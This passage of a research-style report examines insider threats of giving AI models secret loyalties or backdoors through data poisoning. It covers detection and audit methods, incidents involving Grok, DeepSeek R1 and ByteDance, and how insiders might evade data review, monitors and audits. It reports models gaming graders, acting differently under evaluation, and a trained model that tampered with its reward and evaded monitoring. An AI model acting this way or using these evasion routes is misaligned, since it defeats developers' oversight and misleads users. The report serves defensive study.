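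One of the eight is fairly close to a narrow loyalty. It favoured redistribution of wealth, but only when a user claimed a connection to the US federal government and asked for a position on policy. It scored 0.32, well above chance but less than half the score of a model that reacted to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Because there was only one model of this kind, it is unclear whether requiring both conditions made it harder to find.

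Haselhorst and colleagues made the test a little easier by including a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor looking for an obscure loyalty might not have any such prompts. But the method held up well against an attacker who knew about it, since the evasion the researchers tried could not remove the signal without also weakening the hidden behaviour.

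### Recovering a trigger

If a backdoor's trigger is a fixed phrase, a defender may be able to recover it from the model. *Trigger in the Haystack* describes a Microsoft scanner that makes use of the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. The scanner gets a suspect model to reproduce memorised text, picks out phrases that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention patterns. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

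Microsoft tested the method on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most cases but not all, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

The scanner works only if the model has memorised the poisoned text and that text contains a repeated phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on one of their own backdoors, which responds to a type of message rather than to particular words. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced was related to the backdoor. The scanner would probably also miss a loyalty triggered by a situation, but it might detect one triggered by a password.

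Another method searches for triggers without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from the model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar fixed the rule before building further triggers to test it on, which guards against tailoring a method to its own examples. But attackers who knew the method defeated it completely, and their backdoors still worked every time. This weakness matters more for insiders, since an engineer at the company may know which scanner it uses.

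A developer may be able to remove a suspected backdoor without finding its trigger. In targeted latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs a model's activations and trains it to behave well anyway. This removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary safety training in the models researchers tested. Nobody seems to have tried this method on a secret loyalty.

### Access and suspicion together

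The table sets out what the investigators had in each experiment and what they found.

| Hidden behaviour | Access | What the investigator suspected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to a politician (Lamerton and Roger) | Training data | Nothing specific | Some poisoned conversations found, at high poison fractions |
| The same loyalty | Queries | A loyalty, and when it activates | Nothing found |
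| The same loyalty | Queries | A loyalty to that politician | Revealed in 3–6% of answers by the three main models |
| Exploiting reward models (Marks and colleagues) | Training data, weights and queries | Something hidden | Found by all three teams |
| Exploiting reward models (Marks and colleagues) | Queries | Something hidden | Missed by the only team |
| Fourteen behaviours (*AuditBench*) | Queries | Something hidden | Found in 31–58% of attempts, depending on the tool |
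| Open sabotage (Treutlein and colleagues) | Queries | Sabotage | All three saboteurs found |
| Fixed trigger phrase (Microsoft's scanner) | Model outputs and internal workings | Nothing specific | Trigger usually recovered |
| Slant towards redistribution (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Internal workings and a clean model | Nothing specific | Related prompts ranked well above chance |

Investigators with little prior information have succeeded mainly when the behaviour was common, blatant or tied to a fixed phrase. The loyalty to a politician was none of these, and auditors who could only question the model failed to detect it until they knew whom the model might be loyal to. Access to both the training data and the model's weights is the most promising combination. All three teams that had both in the auditing game succeeded, but they examined the same model. No one appears to have repeated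 the game with a secretly loyal model, which would be the most useful test of whether a developer could catch an insider.

A developer would begin such an investigation with more information than most of these auditors had. It has the data and the weights, and can compare the suspect model with earlier versions. It also knows which employees could have changed the data, which gives it some idea of whom a loyalty might serve. A tip from a colleague or an odd entry in an access log could reveal the principal's name, the only information that made a difference in Lamerton and Roger's audits. The developer loses much of this advantage if the insider controls the logs or the investigation.

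## Recorded cases of tampering and hidden favouritism

In the audit experiments, researchers had planted the hidden behaviour themselves and knew what it was. Outside the laboratory, nobody has publicly identified an insider who implanted a loyalty through training data, and as of 4 December 2026 no news report appears to describe such a case. To prove that it had happened, an investigator would need the poisoned examples, a record of who added them, and evidence that they made the model favour somebody. In the most similar public cases, nobody has presented even the poisoned examples from a model's training data.

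### An intern who disrupted training

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. It acknowledged this in October, after speculation spread on Chinese social media, as Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern worked on advertising technology and used malicious code to disrupt the training of one of the team's models, according to Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. According to online rumours, the intern resented how the team shared out its resources, and the sabotage caused tens of millions of dollars in losses.

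ByteDance called the losses exaggerated but did not publish its own figure. It also denied that the intern had disrupted 8,000 graphics processors. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, the company said that neither its commercial operations nor its large language models had been harmed. Only the dismissal and the interference are therefore well established, but the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) presented $10 million in damage as a fact.

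The company does not appear to have explained how it discovered the interference. Engineers tend to notice sabotage because they look for the cause when a training run goes wrong. They have no such reason to look for a planted loyalty, since the run finishes normally and the model performs well on ordinary tests. The intern was able to reach a training run and damage it despite being very junior, but there is no sign that the intern attempted the different task of teaching a model to favour a particular person.

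### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI has twice blamed an insider's act, or something close to it, for political changes in Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Both times someone had edited Grok's system prompt, not its training data.

Early in 2025, Grok was naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. Someone then changed Grok's prompt to stop it from doing so. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI admitted the change and attributed it to an employee who had come from OpenAI. The effect resembled that of a secret loyalty, because a widely used chatbot protected two specific people, one of whom owned the company.

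The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For a few hours, Grok answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, with claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk had repeatedly amplified. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI named no culprit this time, and the person's identity and motive are not publicly known. It promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible.

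Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and that whoever tampered with the prompt bypassed it. A rule that a colleague must approve changes to a dataset could fail in the same way if the system does not enforce it.

However, a prompt is much easier to investigate than poisoned data. It is a short text that the company can read and restore, and the model can often repeat it. SpaceDaily reports that one of Grok's replies said its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise the topic. A model that has learned a habit from thousands of examples may have no such text to repeat.

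Even a direct instruction may have had unintended effects. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly included an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives in general. xAI had not confirmed the connection.

The Decoder also describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok still softened its answers about Musk and Trump, although xAI had removed the February instruction. It suggests xAI may have used fine-tuning or another control that users could not see. If so, the favouritism now came from the model or the software around it rather than the prompt. But Grok had also become more cautious on other subjects, such as climate change, so an ordinary update that made it more cautious on all political topics would explain the tests about as well.

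### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

A few months later, Grok showed a preference that nobody had written into its prompt. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. The same week, Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, as he describes in his blog post *Grok*. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel".

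Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked Grok about the same conflict and found that 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views. This figure shows how heavily Grok relied on Musk for one question, but not how often it consulted him. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) adds that TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on several other contested topics.

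Grok's behaviour also varied. In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and produced a table of arguments on both sides.

The system prompt did not mention Musk, and it told the model to look for sources representing all parties. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed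 to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

The planned fix implies that the tendency was at least partly in the trained model, so this is the closest public case to learned favouritism. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites what appears to be the same incident in arguing that the danger is real. But nobody has shown that the tendency was deliberate, as it would have to be to count as a secret loyalty.

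An engineer could have trained Grok to defer to Musk, and some of its answers would have looked the same. The details fit Willison's explanation better. A loyalty meant to spread Musk's opinions should not depend on whether the user writes "you" or "one", and a model built to conceal its loyalty should not display its searches for Musk's posts. A clumsy attempt could still have had both flaws. xAI's account is weak evidence, since the company had an obvious interest in calling the behaviour an accident. Checking Grok's training data for examples that taught the model to consult its owner could settle the matter, but no outsider appears to have done so.

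### Two suspicions about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that an individual security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, backdoored DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025. Pliny had placed text in public code repositories, and they write that DeepSeek trained on it. This would be a real case of poisoned training data in a prominent model. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), which Pliny wrote with Figueroa, so the person who claimed the success also helped write the evidence for it. The post appeared on the site of 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI and markets security products.

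Pliny the Liberator had published a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, for more than 25 models. Figueroa and Pliny report that a prompt referring to this work made R1 drop its safeguards, even though R1 had no live internet connection. They infer that R1 had learned the jailbreaks in training. They also recall a July 2024 prediction that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models, which roughly matches the timing.

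This is weak support. The post doesn't describe anyone examining R1's training data, trying the same request without Pliny's name, or comparing R1 with a model trained before the collection existed. R1 might have had weak safeguards that many prompts could defeat, or it might have learned who Pliny was from ordinary discussion online and gone along with the prompt. The post cites Figueroa's own message on X about the result as confirmation.

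Some observers made a similar claim of data poisoning about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, but Pliny had described using the model's search tool to fetch text planted online. Vitaly Simonovich, a threat researcher at Cato Networks, told The Stack he would classify this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it retrieves while answering. That would not explain R1's behaviour if R1 really was offline, but the other explanations still apply. The claim about R1 is plausible but unproven. Even if it is true, it involves an outsider, and the behaviour would serve anyone who knew the prompt.

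The other suspicion is closer to a secret loyalty. Security researchers reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, which are politically sensitive subjects in China. Insecure code became up to 50 per cent more likely, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. A backdoor that served the Chinese state might have this effect, but it could also be an accident if training the model to avoid these subjects made it worse at any task that mentioned them.

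The effect itself is also uncertain. On the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz posted an informal re-check, and a commenter who read the answers to prompts without sensitive terms concluded that DeepSeek's model wrote insecure code all the time. Sensitive terms could still increase the rate, but an increase is harder to measure when the baseline is high, particularly if another AI model judges which code is insecure.

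### Incidents in 2026

In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' web crawlers, to damage the models that train on it. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) relays a claim by The Register's source that the project's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they are insiders using a method open to any outsider. They want to harm AI systems in general, not to make them loyal to anyone, and at the launch it was unclear whether developers would filter the code out.

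OpenAI had two insider cases in October, neither of which involved an accusation of tampering with a model. It fired an employee accused of planting a listening device in an executive conference room, as Wheatley reports in *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). It also parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The first case suggests that an employee may be willing to act against the company's leaders.

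In November, Microsoft researchers demonstrated a backdoor that an attacker can add by editing a model's weights, without any training. The company had not observed attackers using the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

The table sets the main cases against the five conditions that an insider must meet, here shortened to access, learning, persistence, evasion and use.

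| Case | What is known | Conditions it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | An insider disrupted training with malicious code | Access, through code and not data |
| Grok's prompt, February and May 2025 | Edits that xAI did not authorise, by its own account | Access, since the May edit got round a review; use, since the answers reached the public; evasion, which failed |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | The model sometimes looked up Musk's views | Use; learning only if someone trained it to do so |
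| DeepSeek R1 jailbreak, 2025 | A prompt bypassed the safeguards | Access and learning, if the planted text was in the training data |
| DeepSeek R1 insecure code | Researchers report more flaws with sensitive terms | Learning and evasion, if the pattern is real and deliberate |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | A campaign to feed crawlers faulty code | Access, from outside |

No case bears on persistence, because none involves a behaviour that someone is known to have planted before further training.

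### How much the lack of cases proves

Suppose insiders have made *m* attempts to implant a loyalty, and each independently has a probability *d* of becoming public. The chance that the public has heard of none is

(1 − *d*)^*m*

Nobody knows the real value of *d*. If it is 50 per cent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five attempts would become public, so the lack of cases would be good evidence that there have been very few attempts. If it is 5 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance that even 20 attempts would produce no public cases.

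An attempt becomes public only if someone discovers it and discloses it. ByteDance took about two months to acknowledge that it had dismissed its intern, and did so only after rumours had spread. A company that found a planted loyalty in a product used by millions would have stronger reasons to stay quiet, and could retrain the model without explaining why.

The most skilful attempts are also the least likely to be discovered. Grok's off-topic replies in May 2025 became public within hours because they appeared in conversations about baseball. A model that slightly favoured one supplier in purchasing advice might never attract a complaint. If there have been other attempts, the known cases are therefore probably cruder than average.

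It may well be that no insider has ever given a model a secret loyalty. Models have only recently become able to do much for whoever they secretly serve, so until now an insider would have risked a career for a small reward. The lack of recorded cases fits this explanation as well as it fits successful concealment.

The public record can also make tampering look more common than it is, because people readily suspect a plot when a model behaves oddly. Researchers have cited both Grok 4's searches and the R1 jailbreak as real-world examples, although nobody has shown that the first was intentional or traced the second to training data.

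## How researchers judge the insider threat

No insider attack of this kind has been confirmed, so anyone estimating the likelihood of one has to rely on judgement. The researchers who have published such judgements give no probabilities. They expect the threat to grow as models improve, but they emphasise different insiders and different defences.

### Who might try

Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely to tamper with an AI model and rate insiders "moderately likely" to do so. Insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak, but they risk prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne give terrorist organisations the same rating but expect them to use cruder methods.

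These categories overlap, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee. A state that wanted to poison post-training data would generally need a recruit or stolen credentials. Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning may succeed more often at this stage than in pretraining. If recruits count as insiders, the insider threat is larger than the "moderately likely" rating suggests.

In the United States, the law might deter an engineer or executive less if no foreign government is backing them. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether it covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

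In his May 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Dave Banerjee names states and company leaders as his greatest concerns. Leaders can reach the training systems, use versions of a model without safety restrictions and bypass monitoring. He also expects their jobs to be among the last that AI takes over, so they would still be in place when a loyal model became most valuable. These are reasons to think that executives could create a secret loyalty, but not that they would want to. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could tempt executives more than anything has before, and they cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what concentrated power can lead to. Those frauds show that leaders can keep serious wrongdoing going inside a large company for years, although all three eventually came to light.

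Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's January 2026 note, judges the threat more by what the model can do than by the insider's job title. His threshold for catastrophe is AI that does expert-level AI research. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors and pass the loyalty on, so an insider would have to succeed only once. He thought black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of January 2026. That view looks weaker for narrow loyalties, because four months later Lamerton and Roger reported that auditors who did not know whom the model was loyal to had failed to find such a loyalty even in small open models.

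The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more optimistic about defence than the other works, mainly because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary that defenders can test for.

Agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people wrote them. Davidson, Banerjee, Lamerton and Roger are all among the position paper's 12 authors. Banerjee acknowledges in an earlier post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, that he drew heavily on Forethought's report on coups. Lamerton writes in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* that he proposed his experiment after hearing Davidson on a podcast, and that Forethought introduced him to Roger. He adds that very few people work on the subject. People who doubt that a threat is important seldom spend months writing about it, so the published opinions probably lean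 towards concern, though they may still be right.

### Whether today's models are capable enough

Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. If they are right, an insider would gain little yet from giving a model a broad loyalty. Evidence from later in 2026 has weakened their judgment but not overturned it.

Models now show a good deal of situational awareness. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, partway through training, reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without being prompted to. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly.

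A model can also pass tests while being badly misaligned. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in evaluations that had no clear grader. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish it from models in commercial use. However, Hacker-Opus appears to seek reward within the current task and is not loyal to anyone. It may look harmless in many tests because they offer no reward to seek, rather than because it is hiding a plan.

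AI models also work more independently than before. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. People still set the overall direction and decide what to release, so AI research has not yet reached the point that worries Davidson most. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

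Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which an AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using it chose that option 86 per cent of the time. They do not say how often people would have chosen it unaided, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear. The agent was also assigned its bias rather than acquiring it from poisoned training data. Still, the trial suggests that an agent with a hidden bias could already be useful to a principal.

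No published experiment has combined these abilities in one model that works for a chosen principal over a long period. Greater ability doesn't make a model easier to direct. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. An insider who wants a model to pursue a principal's goals has the same problem, with less data and fewer chances to test the result openly. One of the position paper's authors accepted something like this in a reply to a comment on Forethought's summary of the paper. He explained that the threat he had in mind assumes developers are fairly good at instilling goals. Progress in making models do what their developers want could therefore also help someone make them loyal to a single person.

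### The advantage of moving last

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. If an attacker plants web pages in January and the developer adopts a better filter in June, the attacker cannot revise the copies the developer has already collected. The defender can also use each finding to guide the next search, and can apply methods invented after the attacker wrote the poison.

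The argument is sound for an outsider, but it depends on the attacker not knowing how the defender will inspect the data. An engineer who can see which data a filter accepts or rejects knows something about the inspection before attempting an attack. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the poison in a company's tests may catch far less of the poison added by someone who has studied it. Davidson suggests that attackers may have a very strong advantage if they can repeatedly test their attacks against the defender's audits, in which case companies should keep some details of the audits from most of their own staff.

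Defenders keep part of their advantage, because an engineer cannot study a check that a separate team runs in secret or one that researchers have yet to invent. But a new method can find old poison only if the company has kept the data and the engineer cannot alter the stored copy. The engineer may also get more than one attempt, since companies keep training their models after release.

An insider who can change the inspection is a more serious problem. Forethought warns in its summary that someone with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor. It cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens what another model reads and writes. The classifier lost so little of its general effectiveness that testers could have missed the change. Many data filters are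 also trained models, so the same kind of attack might work on them. If the insider had compromised the filter as well as the data, inspecting the data for longer with that filter would not help. The position paper therefore recommends getting evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems they evaluate.

Banerjee's essay gives two more reasons to think that defenders have an advantage. A company could rehearse the attack on its own models and learn what traces it leaves, which it can't do for a fault that nobody designed. An attacker will also want to check that the loyalty worked, so there must be some way to detect it. Banerjee presents this as a weak claim, and it has a gap, because the attacker knows the principal and the activation condition, which are what the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment needed.

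He answers that there are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly company leaders and senior officials, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. An audit that tested each principal under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 25,000 conversations for the short list and up to 2 million for the long one. An automated tester could easily manage the smaller number. But the 50 conditions are only a guess, and an executive who controlled the audit could leave a name off the list.

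### What a low count gives someone with access

Researchers have found that 250 documents can implant a backdoor, and anyone can write 250 web pages. But Anthropic argues that outsiders are limited more by whether they can get documents into the training data than by how many they need, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make that page longer.

An insider who can add 250 documents to a dataset could often add many more, so a low count helps them mainly by making discovery less likely. Suppose a colleague reads 1,000 random documents from a pretraining corpus of 260 million. If a backdoor needed 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 155,000 documents, the colleague would have a 45 per cent chance of reading at least one. With 250 documents, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. In this sense, the low count matters more for insiders.

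A low number of poisoned examples helps an insider much less in fine-tuning, the main entry point for the post-training attacks that Banerjee and Aarne consider more promising. If 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a colleague who reads 1,000 of them has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With 90 poisoned examples the chance is 59 per cent, and with 20 it is 18 per cent. An insider who poisons fine-tuning data therefore depends less on the low number and more on colleagues not recognising the poisoned examples they read.

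The low counts also come from simple backdoors, and a loyalty may need far more examples. But one attack on Davidson's list would need only a simple backdoor, in which a password removes a model's safety restrictions. An insider would then use the unrestricted model to help implant a full loyalty in a later model. Davidson finds this attack much less worrying than a direct loyalty but possibly harder to defend against. The closest published match is Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning work, in which fewer than 100 poisoned examples made a model comply with harmful requests. However, clean preference training removed a backdoor of this kind in Sanderson's experiments.

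### The engineer and the executive

An engineer who acts alone has to hide the poisoned data from colleagues, because anyone who finds and recognises it can raise the alarm. The fewer items the engineer adds, the lower the risk of being caught.

An executive could instead order the data openly and hide only its purpose. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company asks for 50,000 training conversations, saying they will correct unfair criticism of a major shareholder. The data team writes them, a reviewer checks their quality, and the records show who approved them. Anyone checking a random sample of the data would find these conversations almost immediately, but nobody would treat them as poison. Needing only 250 examples would not help this executive, because using 50,000 would not expose the plan.

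The executive's risk comes from people. If *w* employees know enough to be suspicious and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*w*

With 20 such employees and a 5 per cent chance for each, this probability is 64 per cent, and with three employees it is 14 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, when in practice colleagues influence each other. An engineer working alone has no accomplices, whereas an executive needs either trusted subordinates or a story that most people will believe.

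AI agents could reduce the number of witnesses. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of those. They estimate that people see roughly one in a million records, or fewer. If agents prepared the shareholder's 50,000 conversations, employees might not read any of them.

Banerjee thinks one researcher would need help from AI to implant a sophisticated loyalty, and that the company could therefore catch such an attempt by monitoring the instructions people give to its AI agents. Monitoring would miss an engineer who wrote a few dozen examples by hand, and an executive might be able to exempt certain accounts from it.

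Data review is therefore the relevant safeguard against the engineer, and even more so against a contractor, who usually can't see how the review works. Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring a primary line of defence, which is reasonable when the attacker has to slip examples past colleagues. It protects against an executive only if reviewers ask why the data exists, not only whether it is good, and can take their doubts to someone the executive cannot overrule. For that reason, Forethought's summary recommends that nobody, including executives, be trusted by default with access to the training pipeline.

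### Easier ways to misuse access

Even if poisoning works, an insider with this much access may have no reason to use it. Davidson himself thinks replacing a company's model with a secretly loyal copy could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. An insider could also change the model's standing instructions, as someone at xAI apparently did with Grok, and see the effect the same day. Someone who poisons data has to wait for training to finish, possibly for months, without knowing whether the model will learn the intended loyalty.

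An insider could also steal a model instead of poisoning it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical lead security engineer who smuggles out a model's weights. It argues that systems secure against their own staff are cumbersome to use, so organisations plausibly remain vulnerable to the people with the highest clearance. Those people could probably alter training data too, but theft would give them something valuable immediately. Banerjee and Aarne similarly think criminal gangs are unlikely to poison training data, because stealing weights or holding data to ransom pays better for less effort.

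An executive may not need to break a rule. Banerjee and Aarne observe that editorial standards are hard to distinguish from enforced loyalty, since news networks already impose editorial policies and social media companies decide what to moderate. A chief executive could present favouritism as company policy and train it into the model with the staff's knowledge. The loyalty would be secret only if the company didn't tell users about the policy, but even then employees might see nothing worth reporting.

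The easier methods are also easier to discover and undo, which is a reason to take poisoning seriously anyway. A checksum can reveal a swapped model, and a company can restore an altered prompt, but the company will treat a poisoned model it trained itself as genuine. As companies block the simpler routes, poisoning should become relatively more attractive to an insider who wants a lasting effect. But if a company does not yet reliably prevent model swaps, doing so would probably reduce the risk of a secret loyalty more than reading the training data would.
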